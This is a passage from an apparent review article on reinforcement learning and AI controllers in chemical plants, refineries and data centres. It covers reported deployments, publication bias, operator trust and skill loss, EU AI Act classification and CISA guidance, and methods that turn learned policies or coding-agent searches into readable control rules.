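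RL is still at an early stage compared with MPC, even if all these controllers are in use. Imubit's total is 3–5% of the number of MPC applications around 2000. A count of RL installations could include idle controllers, as the MPC count did.

Microsoft has also left the market. In 2020 it opened a public preview of Project Bonsai, a service that helped engineers without a background in AI train controllers for industrial equipment. The Thai chemical company SCG was one of its users. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts Industrial Metaverse Team* (February 2023) passed on a report that Microsoft had laid off about 100 people in a team linked to Bonsai.

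Microsoft had discontinued Bonsai by October, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft abruptly axes Metaverse project, triggers staff layoffs* (2023). Greener's *Microsoft Shuts Down Industrial Metaverse AI Projects* reports that Bonsai ended before AirSim, a simulation project that Microsoft planned to close in December. Both projects were part of Microsoft's plans for an "industrial metaverse", which it was cutting back at the time.

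The end of Bonsai is therefore weak evidence about how well its controllers worked, but stronger evidence of a commercial risk. A distillation column may run for 30 years, and a plant that relies on an outside service to retrain its controller needs a way to keep operating if the service closes.

### What companies announced in 2026

Three announcements from 2026 describe AI that runs plants or helps run them. None mentions reinforcement learning, and the systems differ in how much they leave to the operator.

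Honeywell demonstrated a control platform called Experion Cognition at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. According to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026), its AI agents detect abnormal situations early and respond with recommendations or automated decisions, so some of its actions may happen in closed loop. But this was a proof of concept, and the companies cite a potential increase in efficiency without giving a measured figure. Borouge calls it the petrochemical industry's first autonomous operation with AI, although the Yokkaichi test took place four years earlier. "Autonomous" evidently means different things in the two cases, since the Yokkaichi controller moves two valves and Experion Cognition handles faults in a control room.

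COMPAS, a system from the German company Evonik Oxeno, recommends an efficient operating point on a dashboard, and the operator decides whether to use it. Engineers ran more than a million operating scenarios in a physical simulation, then trained neural networks to reproduce the results in fractions of a second. The networks learned from these results rather than by trial and error with a reward. Evonik reports that steam use per tonne fell by about 6% in the first applications, which include the production of 1-butene, and says the reduction could reach 9–18% in the long term.

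Evonik Oxeno and ENEOS both separate hydrocarbons with similar boiling points, but their steam savings are not directly comparable. Evonik Oxeno's 6% is measured on steam per tonne, while the 40% from Yokkaichi covers only the steam that kept a level steady. COMPAS shows that a good process model and an operator can reduce a plant's steam use without RL.

The Chinese control company SUPCON goes furthest towards automatic operation. Its system at Jingbo Petrochemical's refinery uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, trained on time series from plants. Software agents handle tasks such as switching to a different crude oil, which used to take eight hours and more than 100 manual actions. *人民日报报道* (2026), a promotional article on the Chinese site Sina Finance, reports that manual operations fell by over 80% and that variations in furnace outlet temperature narrowed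 from ±2 °C to ±1 °C around the target.

The article describes closed-loop optimisation, and an engineer at the refinery says that staff now supervise work they used to do themselves. The body of the article gives a 90% drop in alarms as an estimate and a yearly benefit of about 5 million yuan as a forecast, with at least 4 million of that coming from a higher yield of valuable products. The introduction, however, presents both figures as results and puts the benefit at over 5 million yuan.

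### The cases side by side

The table lists the RL cases. The announcements from 2026 are not in it, since nothing in them indicates RL.

| Case | What the controller adjusts | Baseline | Duration | Result | Reported by | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi | Two valves on a butadiene column | Manual control | 35-day test, then more than four years | 40% less steam for keeping the level | ENEOS and Yokogawa | In routine use in 2026 |
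| Aramco, Fadhili | Acid gas removal | Not stated | Not stated | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | Yokogawa and Aramco | In use and under evaluation in October 2025 |
| Two chiller plants | Setpoints and equipment | Tuned automatic rules | Three months per site | 9% and 13% less energy | DeepMind, Google and Trane | Trials finished |
| Google data centres | Cooling equipment | Performance before AI control | First months of operation | About 30% better cooling efficiency | Google and DeepMind | In direct control in 2018 |
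| Four coal power stations | Nothing directly; it recommends boiler settings | Efficiency before operators followed the advice | One to two hours per test | Peak gains of 0.31–0.65 points | Zhan and colleagues | In advisory use when published |
| Imubit's customers | Setpoints or outputs in refineries and other plants | Not stated | Not stated | None given | Buenemann, for Imubit | Over 100 in closed loop, by the company's count |
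| Project Bonsai | A service for training controllers | None | Preview in 2020, closed by October 2023 | None given | Microsoft and trade press | Discontinued |

The controller's developer or seller reported every result in the table, in most cases together with the customer. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the chiller trials show that a developer can publish a careful comparison and describe its own difficulties in detail. But outsiders have too little information to check any of the Fadhili or Imubit results.

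### What counts as a deployment

The number of deployments depends heavily on the definition. A strict definition requires that RL produced the policy, that the policy's actions reach production equipment without a person in between, and that the plant kept using the policy after the trial. The ENEOS column meets all three conditions. Google's data centres met them in 2018, if their method counts as RL. Fadhili will meet them if Aramco keeps the controllers after the evaluation, and Imubit's installations meet them if the company's description is accurate.

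The chiller trials fall short because they ended after three months. In the coal power stations, people entered the actions that the system recommended. This is a real use of RL and may save a lot of coal, but it provides less evidence about safety. An operator can ignore a strange recommendation, whereas only the limits, the fallback and the interlocks can stop a controller in closed loop.

It can also be hard to tell whether a method is RL. At each step, the chiller controller compared predictions for up to 100,000 permitted actions, which resembles ordinary forecasting followed by a search. It counts as RL because it learned each day from the results of the previous day's actions and sometimes tried actions whose outcomes were uncertain.

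COMPAS also uses fast predictions to find good settings, but it learned from a simulation and doesn't act by itself. Plant managers care less about the name of the algorithm than about whether the system acts by itself and how it learns from mistakes, but the name matters a great deal when counting RL deployments. The 2024 review, for example, includes a gas turbine controller that Siemens Energy developed with Dubai's electricity and water authority in 2019, but describes it as a thermodynamic digital twin, which can work without RL.

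One installation can also be counted several times. Fadhili has multiple learned controllers on one unit, and Imubit counts controllers, not plants. If each refinery had five controllers, a count of 100 would represent 20 refineries. A useful count would list sites, units and hours in closed loop separately.

### Why failures stay unpublished

Vendors and their customers have good reasons to announce a successful controller. Yokogawa started selling FKDPP as a service a month before it announced that ENEOS had adopted it, and the staff at Yokkaichi received an award from their president. Neither side has similar reasons to announce a failed trial. The plant switches back to its old controller, the vendor looks for another customer, and confidentiality agreements may cover the data. Often there is no clear moment of failure, because operators gradually use the new controller less.

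Even if learned controllers saved nothing, this selection would produce announcements of large savings. Suppose 50 plants try controllers with no real effect, and differences in weather and feed give the measured savings a standard deviation of 5%. If only plants that measure a saving above 5% publish it, about eight will do so, with an average reported saving of 7.6%. A long trial that alternates between controllers reduces the random error and therefore this bias. Hour-long tests and before-and-after comparisons are much more exposed to it.

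A refinery may also hide a success, such as a way to make more from each barrel, from its competitors. Yokogawa based its claim that ENEOS was the first plant to adopt RL formally for direct control on a search of public sources, which could not have found a confidential installation. More learned controllers are probably running than the public record shows, and a typical one probably performs worse than that record suggests.

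Academic work does little to correct for this. Lademann and colleagues found very few studies of RL on real industrial energy systems, and the one they discuss took place at the same research factory in Darmstadt as their own. Their study is unusual partly because it reports that RL did worse than the rules, which a research site can do without losing a customer.

Buyers can avoid some of the bias by asking the vendor to list every site where it started a project in a given year, and to state how many reached closed loop and how many are still running. The share of hours in closed loop would be even more useful, because an installed controller saves nothing while it is switched off.

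### Manual work or a working rule

The cases with published results cover eight sites, excluding Google's data centres, where the baseline is unclear. At two chiller plants, RL beat a working automatic heuristic. At ENEOS and the four coal power stations, it replaced or advised operators who had been setting values by hand. The baseline at the eighth site, Fadhili, is unknown. The offline RL experiments in a working data centre could be another win over automatic control, if the reported savings were measured against the site's existing controllers.

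Learned controllers have therefore been confirmed to beat a rule already in use only in building cooling. None of these cases includes a published comparison in which closed-loop RL beat a well-tuned PID loop or MPC at a chemical plant or refinery. Imubit's customers may include plants where it did, but the company's count alone isn't enough to tell.

The imbalance partly reflects sensible choices by plants. Automating a task that needs an operator every 15 minutes frees the operator's time and saves steam. Replacing the controller on a loop that already runs well in automatic offers less benefit and carries more risk. ENEOS chose its column for this reason. Such choices give RL its best chance of being useful, but they also mean that production plants seldom test whether it can outperform a good heuristic.

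## What makes operators keep a controller switched on

A controller that did well in its trial saves nothing if operators switch it off, and in most plants they can put almost any loop in manual. The operator is responsible for the unit until the next shift arrives and has to explain any upset. Blaming the controller is a weak defence if the operator could have switched it off.

Operators see risk differently from managers who compare monthly averages, because operators have to answer for upsets but never see the savings. Suppose a learned controller saves €100 a night more than the old rules, and an upset costs €20,000 in off-spec product. The company gains as long as the learned controller causes less than one extra upset in 200 nights.

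### A pump fails at night

Suppose the operator of a factory's hot-water system learns at 2:40 a.m. that a bearing on the second circulation pump is overheating. The pump has to stay off until a mechanic arrives in the morning, and a washing line needs hot water at six. The heuristic controller has three rules. It starts the boiler when the top of the tank falls below 65 °C, starts the second pump when the first reaches 80% of its capacity, and raises the setpoint to 75 °C at five.

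The operator disables the rule for the second pump. One pump will heat the tank more slowly, so she moves the setpoint change from five to four. The rest of the controller keeps running, and she goes back to her other units.

A learned controller that makes all three decisions may cost less to run on an average night, for example because it heats the tank as late as possible. The PLC can block the second pump for this controller too. But the controller may have learned to start late because two pumps could always deliver the heat in time, and the operator can't tell whether it will start earlier with one pump. Her safest choice is to switch off the whole controller and control the boiler, pump and setpoint by hand until morning.

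Engineers can prevent this problem by including pump failures in the training and adding pump availability to the policy's inputs. But they have to think of the failure in advance, whereas an operator can adapt a readable rule to a fault that nobody expected.

### Predicting, diagnosing and changing an action

"Interpretable" can mean that an operator can predict the controller's next action, that an engineer can find the cause of a bad action, or that staff can change the controller's behaviour without retraining it. A controller may do well on one of these and badly on another.

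| | PID loop | Rule table | MPC | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next action | Usually the direction, and roughly the size | Easy if few rules interact | Possible if the screen shows the planned moves | Software can calculate it, but a person can't |
| Diagnosing a bad action | Compare the three terms, then check the tuning and the valve | Find the rule that applied | Check the limits, the cost function and the model's prediction errors | Vary the inputs, then check the reward and the simulator |
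| Changing the behaviour without retraining | Change the setpoint or tuning, or switch to manual | Edit or disable a rule | Change the limits or weights | Change the limits, the mask or any targets the network takes as inputs |

Suppose the tank is at 70.5 °C with a setpoint of 70 °C, but a PID loop still runs the heater at its full 6 kW. With a gain of 1 kW per degree and no derivative term, the proportional term is −0.5 kW, so the integral term must be at least 6.5 kW. It probably kept growing while the heater was at full power. The engineer can reset the integral term and add a limit to it the same afternoon.

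If a neural network did the same thing, the engineer could change one input at a time and recalculate the output. Suppose lowering the forecast electricity price for six o'clock cuts the heater's power to 2 kW. Then the policy was heating early because of the price. To tell whether this was a mistake, the engineer has to check the tank's heat losses and the price difference separately. Correcting a mistake usually means retraining the network, which may also change what the policy does on other nights.

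No operator can solve the optimisation problem in model predictive control (MPC) by hand, but its limits are in degrees and tonnes per hour, and an operator can change one without understanding the rest. A learned controller can have similar settings if its designers build them in from the start. For example, a policy trained with many different temperature limits as an input can respond when an operator changes the limit.

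### Control-room experiments with RL advice

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) tested RL-based recommendations on 47 chemical engineering students in a simulated control room. The students ran a formaldehyde plant through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each. In one, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed, and they had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand.

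Both groups saw written procedures on the screen. One group also had a panel that showed the likely fault, the relevant step of the procedure and an exact recommended value, such as a valve opening. A probabilistic model based on expert knowledge made the diagnosis, and an RL policy calculated the value. If the value fell outside the probabilistic model's range of reasonable values, the panel showed only that range.

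Students with the panel reacted sooner, recovered the plant faster, followed the prescribed actions more accurately, had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. But the consequences, such as a plant shutdown or an overheated reactor, were about the same in both groups, and the students with the panel were less aware of the situation. According to the abstract, awareness increased, but the detailed results show the opposite. The paper scales its averages to between 0 and 1, so the direction of these differences is clearer than their size.

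The advice worked less well when many alarms arrived at once. Accuracy fell and perceived workload rose in the group with the panel. In this scenario, the recommended cooling setting kept swinging up and down, so following it meant constant adjustments while also dealing with the alarms. A policy that a fast computer could carry out can be useless to a busy person. The study suggests either automating the response fully or leaving it to the operator.

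The experiment doesn't show how much RL contributed, because the students with the panel received the diagnosis and the recommended value together. Conventional decision support can help too. Abbas and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment on 32 graduate students by Hsieh and others, in which a system for identifying the right procedure at a nuclear plant cut errors and decision time by 25% each. They also cite a rule-based system for nuclear emergencies that reduced the number of operator tasks by 95% in scenario tests.

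None of the students in either experiment would have had to explain a real upset to a manager. Working operators may be slower to follow advice, and they know more about when to ignore it. Of the six participants Abbas and colleagues looked at closely, the one with the most industry experience relied on the written procedures, and the one with the least followed the AI. Six people are too few to establish a pattern, but a plant should test advice on its experienced operators as well as its trainees.

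### Justified trust and compliance

An explanation can make operators accept more advice without helping them recognise bad advice. Suppose 90 of 100 recommendations are good and 10 are bad, and operators accept 70% of each kind, or 63 good and 7 bad. If an explanation raises both rates to 90%, operators will accept 81 good recommendations and 9 bad ones, so they comply more often but are no better at telling good advice from bad. If they instead accept 81 good ones and only 2 bad ones, their greater trust is justified.

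An experiment would have to include some bad advice to tell these outcomes apart. Abbas and colleagues treated the policy's recommendations as optimal in their scenarios, so following them was almost always right. Their results therefore can't show whether students would have caught a mistake. Students who rated the AI as easier to understand were more aware of the situation, but this is only a correlation. Better explanations might have improved their awareness, or students who understood the plant better might have found the advice easier to understand.

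Trust ratings are also a poor guide to whether operators follow an AI's advice. The experienced participant who relied on the procedures failed to recover the plant, yet gave the AI a higher trust score than a participant who had followed it. The researchers think the experienced participant concluded afterwards that the advice would have helped. To measure trust, a plant should therefore record how operators respond to good and bad recommendations, including bad ones inserted deliberately in simulator exercises.

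CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners recommend that operators ask for explanations with AI outputs, but they call it an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for industrial control. Until there is better evidence, an explanation is no substitute for limits and an easy way to switch the controller off.

### Who notices when performance drifts

A learned controller can get worse even when its software has no fault, because the plant changes from the conditions in the training data. With a simple heuristic, an experienced operator may notice such changes early. If a valve is normally 60% open at a given load and is now 75% open, something has probably fouled or worn. A learned controller that adjusts the valve for prices, weather and demand may leave the operator with no normal position to compare against.

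Software can monitor for drift, but frequent false alarms would make operators ignore it. Suppose a monitor checks the controller every hour and gives a false alarm in 1% of checks. It will raise about 88 false alarms a year. If real drift occurs four times a year and the monitor catches it every time, fewer than one alarm in 20 will be real. Requiring several bad hours in a row before raising an alarm would remove many of the false alarms but delay warnings of real drift.

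CISA recommends logging the AI's inputs and outputs, defining safe operating bounds, and reviewing performance regularly with vendors and operators. Someone has to be responsible for this work. A vendor who sees a change in the data may not know that a repair explains it, while the operator who knows about the repair may not know which inputs the policy depends on. The plant's control engineer is the natural person to combine this information, but may already look after hundreds of loops.

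### Retraining and the vendor's departure

After a maintenance shutdown, a cleaned heat exchanger or a new valve can change how the process responds. A technician can check a PID loop during start-up, but a learned controller may need retraining and new tests.

Retraining need not keep the learned controller out of use for long. If the plant shuts down every two years and retraining takes six weeks, the controller is unavailable about 6% of the time. This assumes the old controller is still in good condition and people are available to do the retraining. If the original project team has moved on, six weeks can easily become a year.

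Even a large supplier can withdraw, as Microsoft did when it ended Project Bonsai. If the vendor leaves, a policy that runs on the plant's own computers can keep running unchanged, but the plant can't update it without the simulator, the reward, the training code and the data. A buyer can ask for these in the contract, perhaps held by a third party until the vendor closes or ends support. CISA advises plants to ask whether a product can run on site without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. It also says that vendors should tell customers about any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate actions.

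### Keeping the skill to take over

Operators who rarely control a process by hand get worse at it. If a learned controller fails once a year in a plant with five shift crews, each crew will have to take over about once every five years, probably during an upset. CISA warns of this loss of skill and recommends training operators to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or the sound of a machine.

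Manual skills are already scarce. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The IT Nerd (2026), a technology news site, takes this figure from an industry coalition's report in *New report urges stronger OT security*. The figure concerns much more than the loss of one controller, and since few plants use RL, ordinary automation must account for most of the problem.

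Advisory mode keeps people involved, but the lower awareness in the formaldehyde experiment suggests that entering recommended values isn't enough practice. Occasionally running the old automatic controller doesn't exercise manual skills either. Operators need simulator drills in which the advice disappears, or planned periods of manual control when the process is steady.

Abbas and colleagues propose that software could detect when an operator is about to fail. Their model predicted failure in the alarm flood with 95.8% accuracy, using process data, alarms and the participants' actions. The software could then offer to take over. This might prevent an accident, but a plant would first need to test the prediction on its own operators. Frequent takeovers would also give them even less practice.

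### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The Act covers learned controllers but normally not PID loops or hand-written rules, because its recitals exclude systems that only follow rules defined by people. For a plant, the main question is whether its learned controller is a "safety component".

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July, narrowed the definition of that term. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for performance optimisation or automation doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The recitals of the official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), add that an AI system doesn't perform a safety function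 merely because it is part of a regulated product.

A safety component can be high-risk in two ways, with different dates.

| Where the safety component is used | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|
| The supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, road traffic, or critical digital infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| A product, such as pressure equipment, that needs a third-party safety assessment under EU law | 2 August 2028 |

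The first row doesn't include chemical production, so a learned controller on a distillation column would be high-risk only under the second row. The 2026 amendment moved most AI requirements for machinery into machinery law.

On a district heating network, a policy that chooses the tank's setpoint would probably not be high-risk under the AI Act if an independent interlock still cut the power at 90 °C, but a neural network that replaced the interlock would be. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* similarly classes an AI pressure sensor in a water network as high-risk, but not demand forecasting to optimise an electricity grid, provided that other systems handle safety. None of its examples for water, gas or heating is a policy that controls a process in closed loop, so borderline cases remain. Separating control from protection, as IEC 61511 requires, should make a plant's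 legal position easier to defend.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (May 2026) add that in the infrastructure category, the user must be an organisation that its government has designated as a "critical entity", according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The guidelines are not binding, and they appeared before the amendment became law.

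The supplier of a high-risk controller must manage risks, use training and test data of suitable quality, write technical documentation, run a quality management system and make human oversight possible. A plant that trains its own policy may have to meet these requirements itself. Most of the technical standards that should explain how to do so are unfinished. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management.

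According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), infrastructure controllers on the market before 2 December 2027 have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them after that date, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A plant that retrains its policy after every shutdown should find out beforehand whether retraining counts as such a modification. Even if its controller isn't high-risk, a plant must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, although the amended Act doesn't require any particular level of knowledge.

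### Guidance from CISA and its partners

The agencies' voluntary guidance covers AI in operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. It covers daily operation in more detail than the AI Act does. CISA recommends checking whether an established technology would meet the need before choosing AI, so anyone proposing a learned controller would have to show why established technology is not enough.

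The agencies also recommend limiting how much AI actively controls equipment without a person in the loop, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. Following this advice strictly would remove much of the benefit of closed-loop RL. A plant could apply it by letting the policy act within narrow limits and requiring approval for larger changes. The plant should also define when to return to a non-AI controller, and the operator should be able to switch the AI off.

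The guidance also recommends that the plant log the AI's decisions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines, so that an investigation can establish whether the operator or the AI opened a valve. It leaves responsibility for functional safety with humans, but it doesn't say that the person on shift should carry all of it. A plant could agree in writing not to blame operators for the result if they leave the learned controller on within its approved limits or switch it off in good faith. Without such an agreement, manual control will often seem safer for the operator even when it is worse for the process.

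### Heuristics that nobody understands

The case for heuristics is weaker when people can read the rules but don't know the reasons for them. Suppose a boiler must stay off for 11 minutes after it stops, and only an engineer who is about to retire knows why. The reason may be a burner that the plant replaced ten years ago. Once the engineer has left, nobody will dare to change the number. A well-run RL project at least leaves a written reward, a simulator and a set of tests, and engineers can run the policy through thousands of situations overnight.

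A controller with many rules is also hard to predict, even if each rule is simple. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, and 20 have more than a million. An operator may understand every line of such a controller and still be surprised by what it does. Plants can reduce the problem by documenting their rules and deleting obsolete ones, but many would first have to find out who is responsible for the rules.

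Operators have also accepted controllers they couldn't follow in detail. MPC is the main example, although many installations ended up disabled. The complaints that reached Honeywell were mostly about operability, so operators probably cared less about understanding the mathematics than about being able to work with the controller.

Experience can make people more or less willing to accept automation. At ENEOS, operators who had already seen the policy in advisory mode still asked whether they could stop it during its first test, but its use later became routine. Hydrocarbon Processing's *ChemE Day 1* (2026) reports that industry panelists described North American companies as cautious about AI, partly because earlier digital projects had disappointed them.

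The ENEOS policy also relieved operators of a chore. An operator has a personal reason to keep a controller like that on, even if its decisions are hard to explain. A learned controller that replaces a working PID loop saves the operator no effort and adds something new to watch, so the reason to keep it on has to be a benefit that goes mostly to someone else.

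## Turning learned behaviour into rules engineers can read

A plant can benefit from RL, or from the simulator built for it, without running a neural network. Software can turn a trained network into a list of rules, or a coding agent (a language model that writes, runs and revises programs by itself) can use the simulator to search for good rules. Either way, the rules run in the ordinary control system like any other heuristic, and engineers can edit them even though they didn't design them.

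### From a network to a decision tree

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests with an action at the end of each path. For the hot-water tank, a tree might switch the heater on if the middle of the tank is below 47 °C, or if it is after 4 a.m. and the top is below 72 °C. Otherwise the heater stays off.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced an algorithm called VIPER that builds such a tree by imitation:

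1. Run the trained network in the simulator and record each state with the action the network chose.
2. Give each record a weight that reflects how much a wrong action would cost in that state.
3. Fit a tree to the weighted records.
4. Run the tree in the simulator and record the states it reaches, each with the action the network would have chosen there.
5. Add these records to the others, repeat from step 2, and finally keep the best tree.

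Step 4 deals with mistakes that the network never makes. Suppose the network always keeps the tank above 50 °C, but the first tree heats too late and lets it cool to 43 °C. The original records contain no example at 43 °C, so the tree's action there is little more than a guess. Running the tree reveals that this example is missing, and the network's action at 43 °C supplies it.

The weight in step 2 is

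$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the expected future reward if the network chooses every action from state $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward if the controller first takes action $a$ and then follows the network. Just before a busy shift, a cold tank might be worth −2 with the heater on and −40 with it off, which gives a weight of 38. With a warm tank at midnight, the values might be −1 and −1.5, a weight of only 0.5. The tree therefore uses most of its branches to get the morning right.

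On the video game Pong, VIPER's decision tree needed 769 nodes (tests and actions) for a perfect score, while a tree trained by imitation without VIPER's weighting needed 7,967. Balancing a pole on a cart took three nodes. Controlling a simulated running robot took 9,757, and the tree still scored slightly less than the network, 4,014 against 4,189.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that software can always list the tests behind an action, but people can't work through a deep tree themselves. The 9,757-node tree could therefore help an engineer diagnose a bad action, but an operator couldn't use it to predict the next one.

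Trees are also easier to check formally than neural networks. Bastani and colleagues ran an automated prover on a 31-node tree that had played a simplified Pong perfectly in tests. The prover found that when the ball starts near the edge, the paddle oscillates and may miss it. The researchers added one condition at the top of the tree, and the prover then confirmed that the controller never loses. Repairing a neural network this way is much harder. But the proof relied on exact equations for the game, and engineers have only an approximate model of a plant.

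### Rules for a simulated bakery

*Simulation-based generation of heuristics for decision-making in stochastic environments* (Körner, Pasterk and colleagues, 2025), a study from TU Wien, applies a variant of VIPER to a simulated shop resembling a small bakery, where three products share machines and customers arrive at random. Every few minutes, the controller starts making one product or none. The researchers trained a DQN policy, extracted a decision tree from it, and pruned the tree, a step they added to VIPER. Pruning replaces a branch with a single action if nearly all the examples in that branch lead to the same action.

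| Scenario | Mean reward (standard deviation) | Extracted tree |
|---|---|---|
| A: five hours, products that keep | 45.74 (4.75) | 11 levels, 62 actions |
| B: 14 hours, perishable products | 80.05 (5.48) | 11 levels, 48 conditions |
| C: like B, with most demand for the most valuable product | 138.04 (12.43) | 3 conditions on the stock of two products |

The extracted rules earned more than the best expert-designed rule in all three scenarios and about as much as the neural network. However, the researchers wrote the expert rules themselves. These rules start production when stock falls below a threshold, and an improved version raises the threshold ahead of busy periods. Neither version includes profit per product, which the researchers mention as a possible refinement. The most valuable product sells for four times as much as the cheapest, and the extracted trees generally favour it.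 A baker could have written the three conditions for scenario C, so some of the gain probably came from comparing the extracted rules with expert rules that left out prices.

The trees for A and B are much harder to follow. Körner and colleagues also warn that small changes in the training data can produce very different trees. A policy retrained after a maintenance shutdown might behave almost as before, but operators might have to learn a completely new set of rules. Heavier pruning shortens the tree, but it can remove branches for rare situations such as emergencies.

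The bakery results are only partial evidence for process control. The simulation had no machine breakdowns, and its decisions resemble supervisory control, with a choice between a few options every few minutes. A valve can take any position, but a tree with fixed actions moves it in jumps, which can make a process oscillate around a threshold. A formula at the end of each path, which Bastani and colleagues used for the pole, would help. Even so, a tree without memory can still leave a steady offset, just as a network can.

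### Coding agents on thirteen flow problems

Extraction starts with a trained network, but a coding agent can write a controller without one. Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, tried this on 13 simulated problems, such as reducing drag in a channel and damping the sloshing in a tank. The agent wrote a controller, ran it, studied the results and revised the code. It had the same measurements and number of simulation steps as RL, but it was not allowed to use neural networks or change the simulator.

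On each problem, the researchers compared the best agent-written controller with the best of three reinforcement learning (RL) methods, PPO, SAC and TD3. The agent-written controllers scored higher on eight problems, matched RL on two and scored lower on three.

One of the clearest wins was in turbulent flow between two walls, where the agent's rule cut drag by almost 40%, compared with about 30% for the best RL policy. At each point on the wall, the rule combines two velocities with fixed weights, averages the result with neighbouring points and limits the action. It has to scale the velocities relative to the rest of the wall; without this step, the score collapsed.

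Readable rules are useful for controlling a falling liquid film, like those in industrial evaporators. The controller measures the shape of a wave upstream and waits 11 steps before acting, roughly the time the wave takes to reach the jet. An engineer could check that delay against the speed of a real film. When the researchers increased the number of jets from five to ten, the agent kept the rule's structure, shortened the delay to eight steps and changed a few other numbers. After about 500 more episodes of search, the new version outperformed the best RL policy.

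The agents did less well at using jets to reduce drag on a cylinder, where their rule scored −0.12 and SAC scored about zero. The rule remained stable when the researchers extended the test from 80 to 400 steps, but PPO's policy did not. When the researchers applied the rule unchanged to a harder version of the flow, its score dropped to −0.62, and it reached 0.24 only after more search.

Two of the 13 controllers don't use the measurements. One of them, which mixes a dissolved substance, alternates between two wall movements every 42 steps. A fixed schedule can't respond to a disturbance, though it can score well in a simulator.

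The study shows that explicit rules can compete with RL, but it includes no controllers designed by human experts, so it doesn't show whether agents design better rules than engineers. The agents also started with whatever their language models had learned about flow control from text, while RL started from scratch. This makes it harder to tell how good the search itself was, though a plant would benefit from that prior knowledge too. Results varied widely with the choice of model. On the seven smaller problems, the average score ranged from 0.50 with Gemini 3 Pro to 1.13 with GPT-5.5, where 1 is the best RL result. Using GPT-5.5 cost about $12 per problem.

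### When short rules fail

A rule that fits on one page can still fail when conditions change. In *ControlHarbor*, Wei, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents one hour per session to write controllers for simulated systems, then graded the controllers on cases the agents hadn't seen. On three walking robots, the agents met a distance target and reached at least 90% of the RL policy's reward in 7 of 27 sessions. All seven controllers failed when the motors were 20% weaker.

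The agents did better when the task explicitly required robustness. In two of nine sessions, they produced a controller for the humanoid robot that kept its speed with weaker motors, a heavier body, less friction and moderate pushes. An RL policy trained with randomised physics did not. However, another randomised RL policy withstood harder pushes than any agent-written controller could, so the ranking depended on the type of disturbance.

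Hidden tests were essential because in 42 of the 115 failed sessions, the agent's last run had passed the five test cases it could see. Five successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence. Agents reached the highest speed in 7 of 9 sessions when they started from a controller that already walked at a lower speed, but in only 2 of 10 when they started from nothing. Most plants already have a working controller, so they would be in the better position.

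Steel rolling is closer to industrial practice. For each pass of a hot slab through the rolls, the controller chooses how much to thin the slab, how fast to roll it and how long to wait. In *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote and revised rules for this task in a simulator. The best program scored 55.5, compared with 41.0 for three simple hand-written rules, and cut the average temperature error from 39 to 8 °C. But in 81 test cases it broke force or torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 for the simple rules. The reward penalised these violations but did not forbid them.

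The best program came from only one of 52 searches. The median search reached 30.4, below the hand-written rules, even though those rules were deliberately simple. A plant that ran only one search would probably have ended up with a worse controller than the one it started with.

Siboni and colleagues also ran an automated audit that proved key safety properties for all 174 programs. But the best program stalled under some conditions that the search had not included. A controller that makes no progress can satisfy every rule about forbidden actions, so the specification must also require it to finish the job. The researchers got better results by keeping several programs, simulating all of them on each new job and using the best. This method suits steel rolling better than a continuous process, because there is time to plan before the slab enters the rolls.

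Rules found by search also inherit the simulator's errors, just as trained networks do. The steel study ran 730 iterations, so the winning rule probably scored best partly because of those errors. Engineers who read the code may notice some of them, such as a delay that is too short for the real pipe, but they are less likely to notice an effect that the simulator leaves out.

### Language models that tune PID loops

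A language model can also keep the control rule and change only the gains, as RL does when it tunes a PID loop. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (Shou, Hong et al., 2026) bases its method on the way engineers retune a loop. The model receives the current gains, the delay, figures such as overshoot and settling time, and a short diagnosis such as "insufficient damping". It proposes new gains, and a simulator tests them. If the response overshoots by 15% or more, doesn't settle, or misses the setpoint by 1% or more, the model receives the result and tries again, with up to eight attempts in total.

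The researchers tested this on 200 deliberately mistuned simulated loops. In one slow loop with a long delay, the first proposal raised the proportional gain from 0.85 to 1.5 and roughly halved the integral gain, and overshoot fell from 45% to 6%.

| Model | Success on first attempt | Success within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 77% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 71.0% | 83% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 15.5% | 15.5% |
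| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on examples | 86.5% | 95% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on examples and then with RL | 94.0% | 95% |

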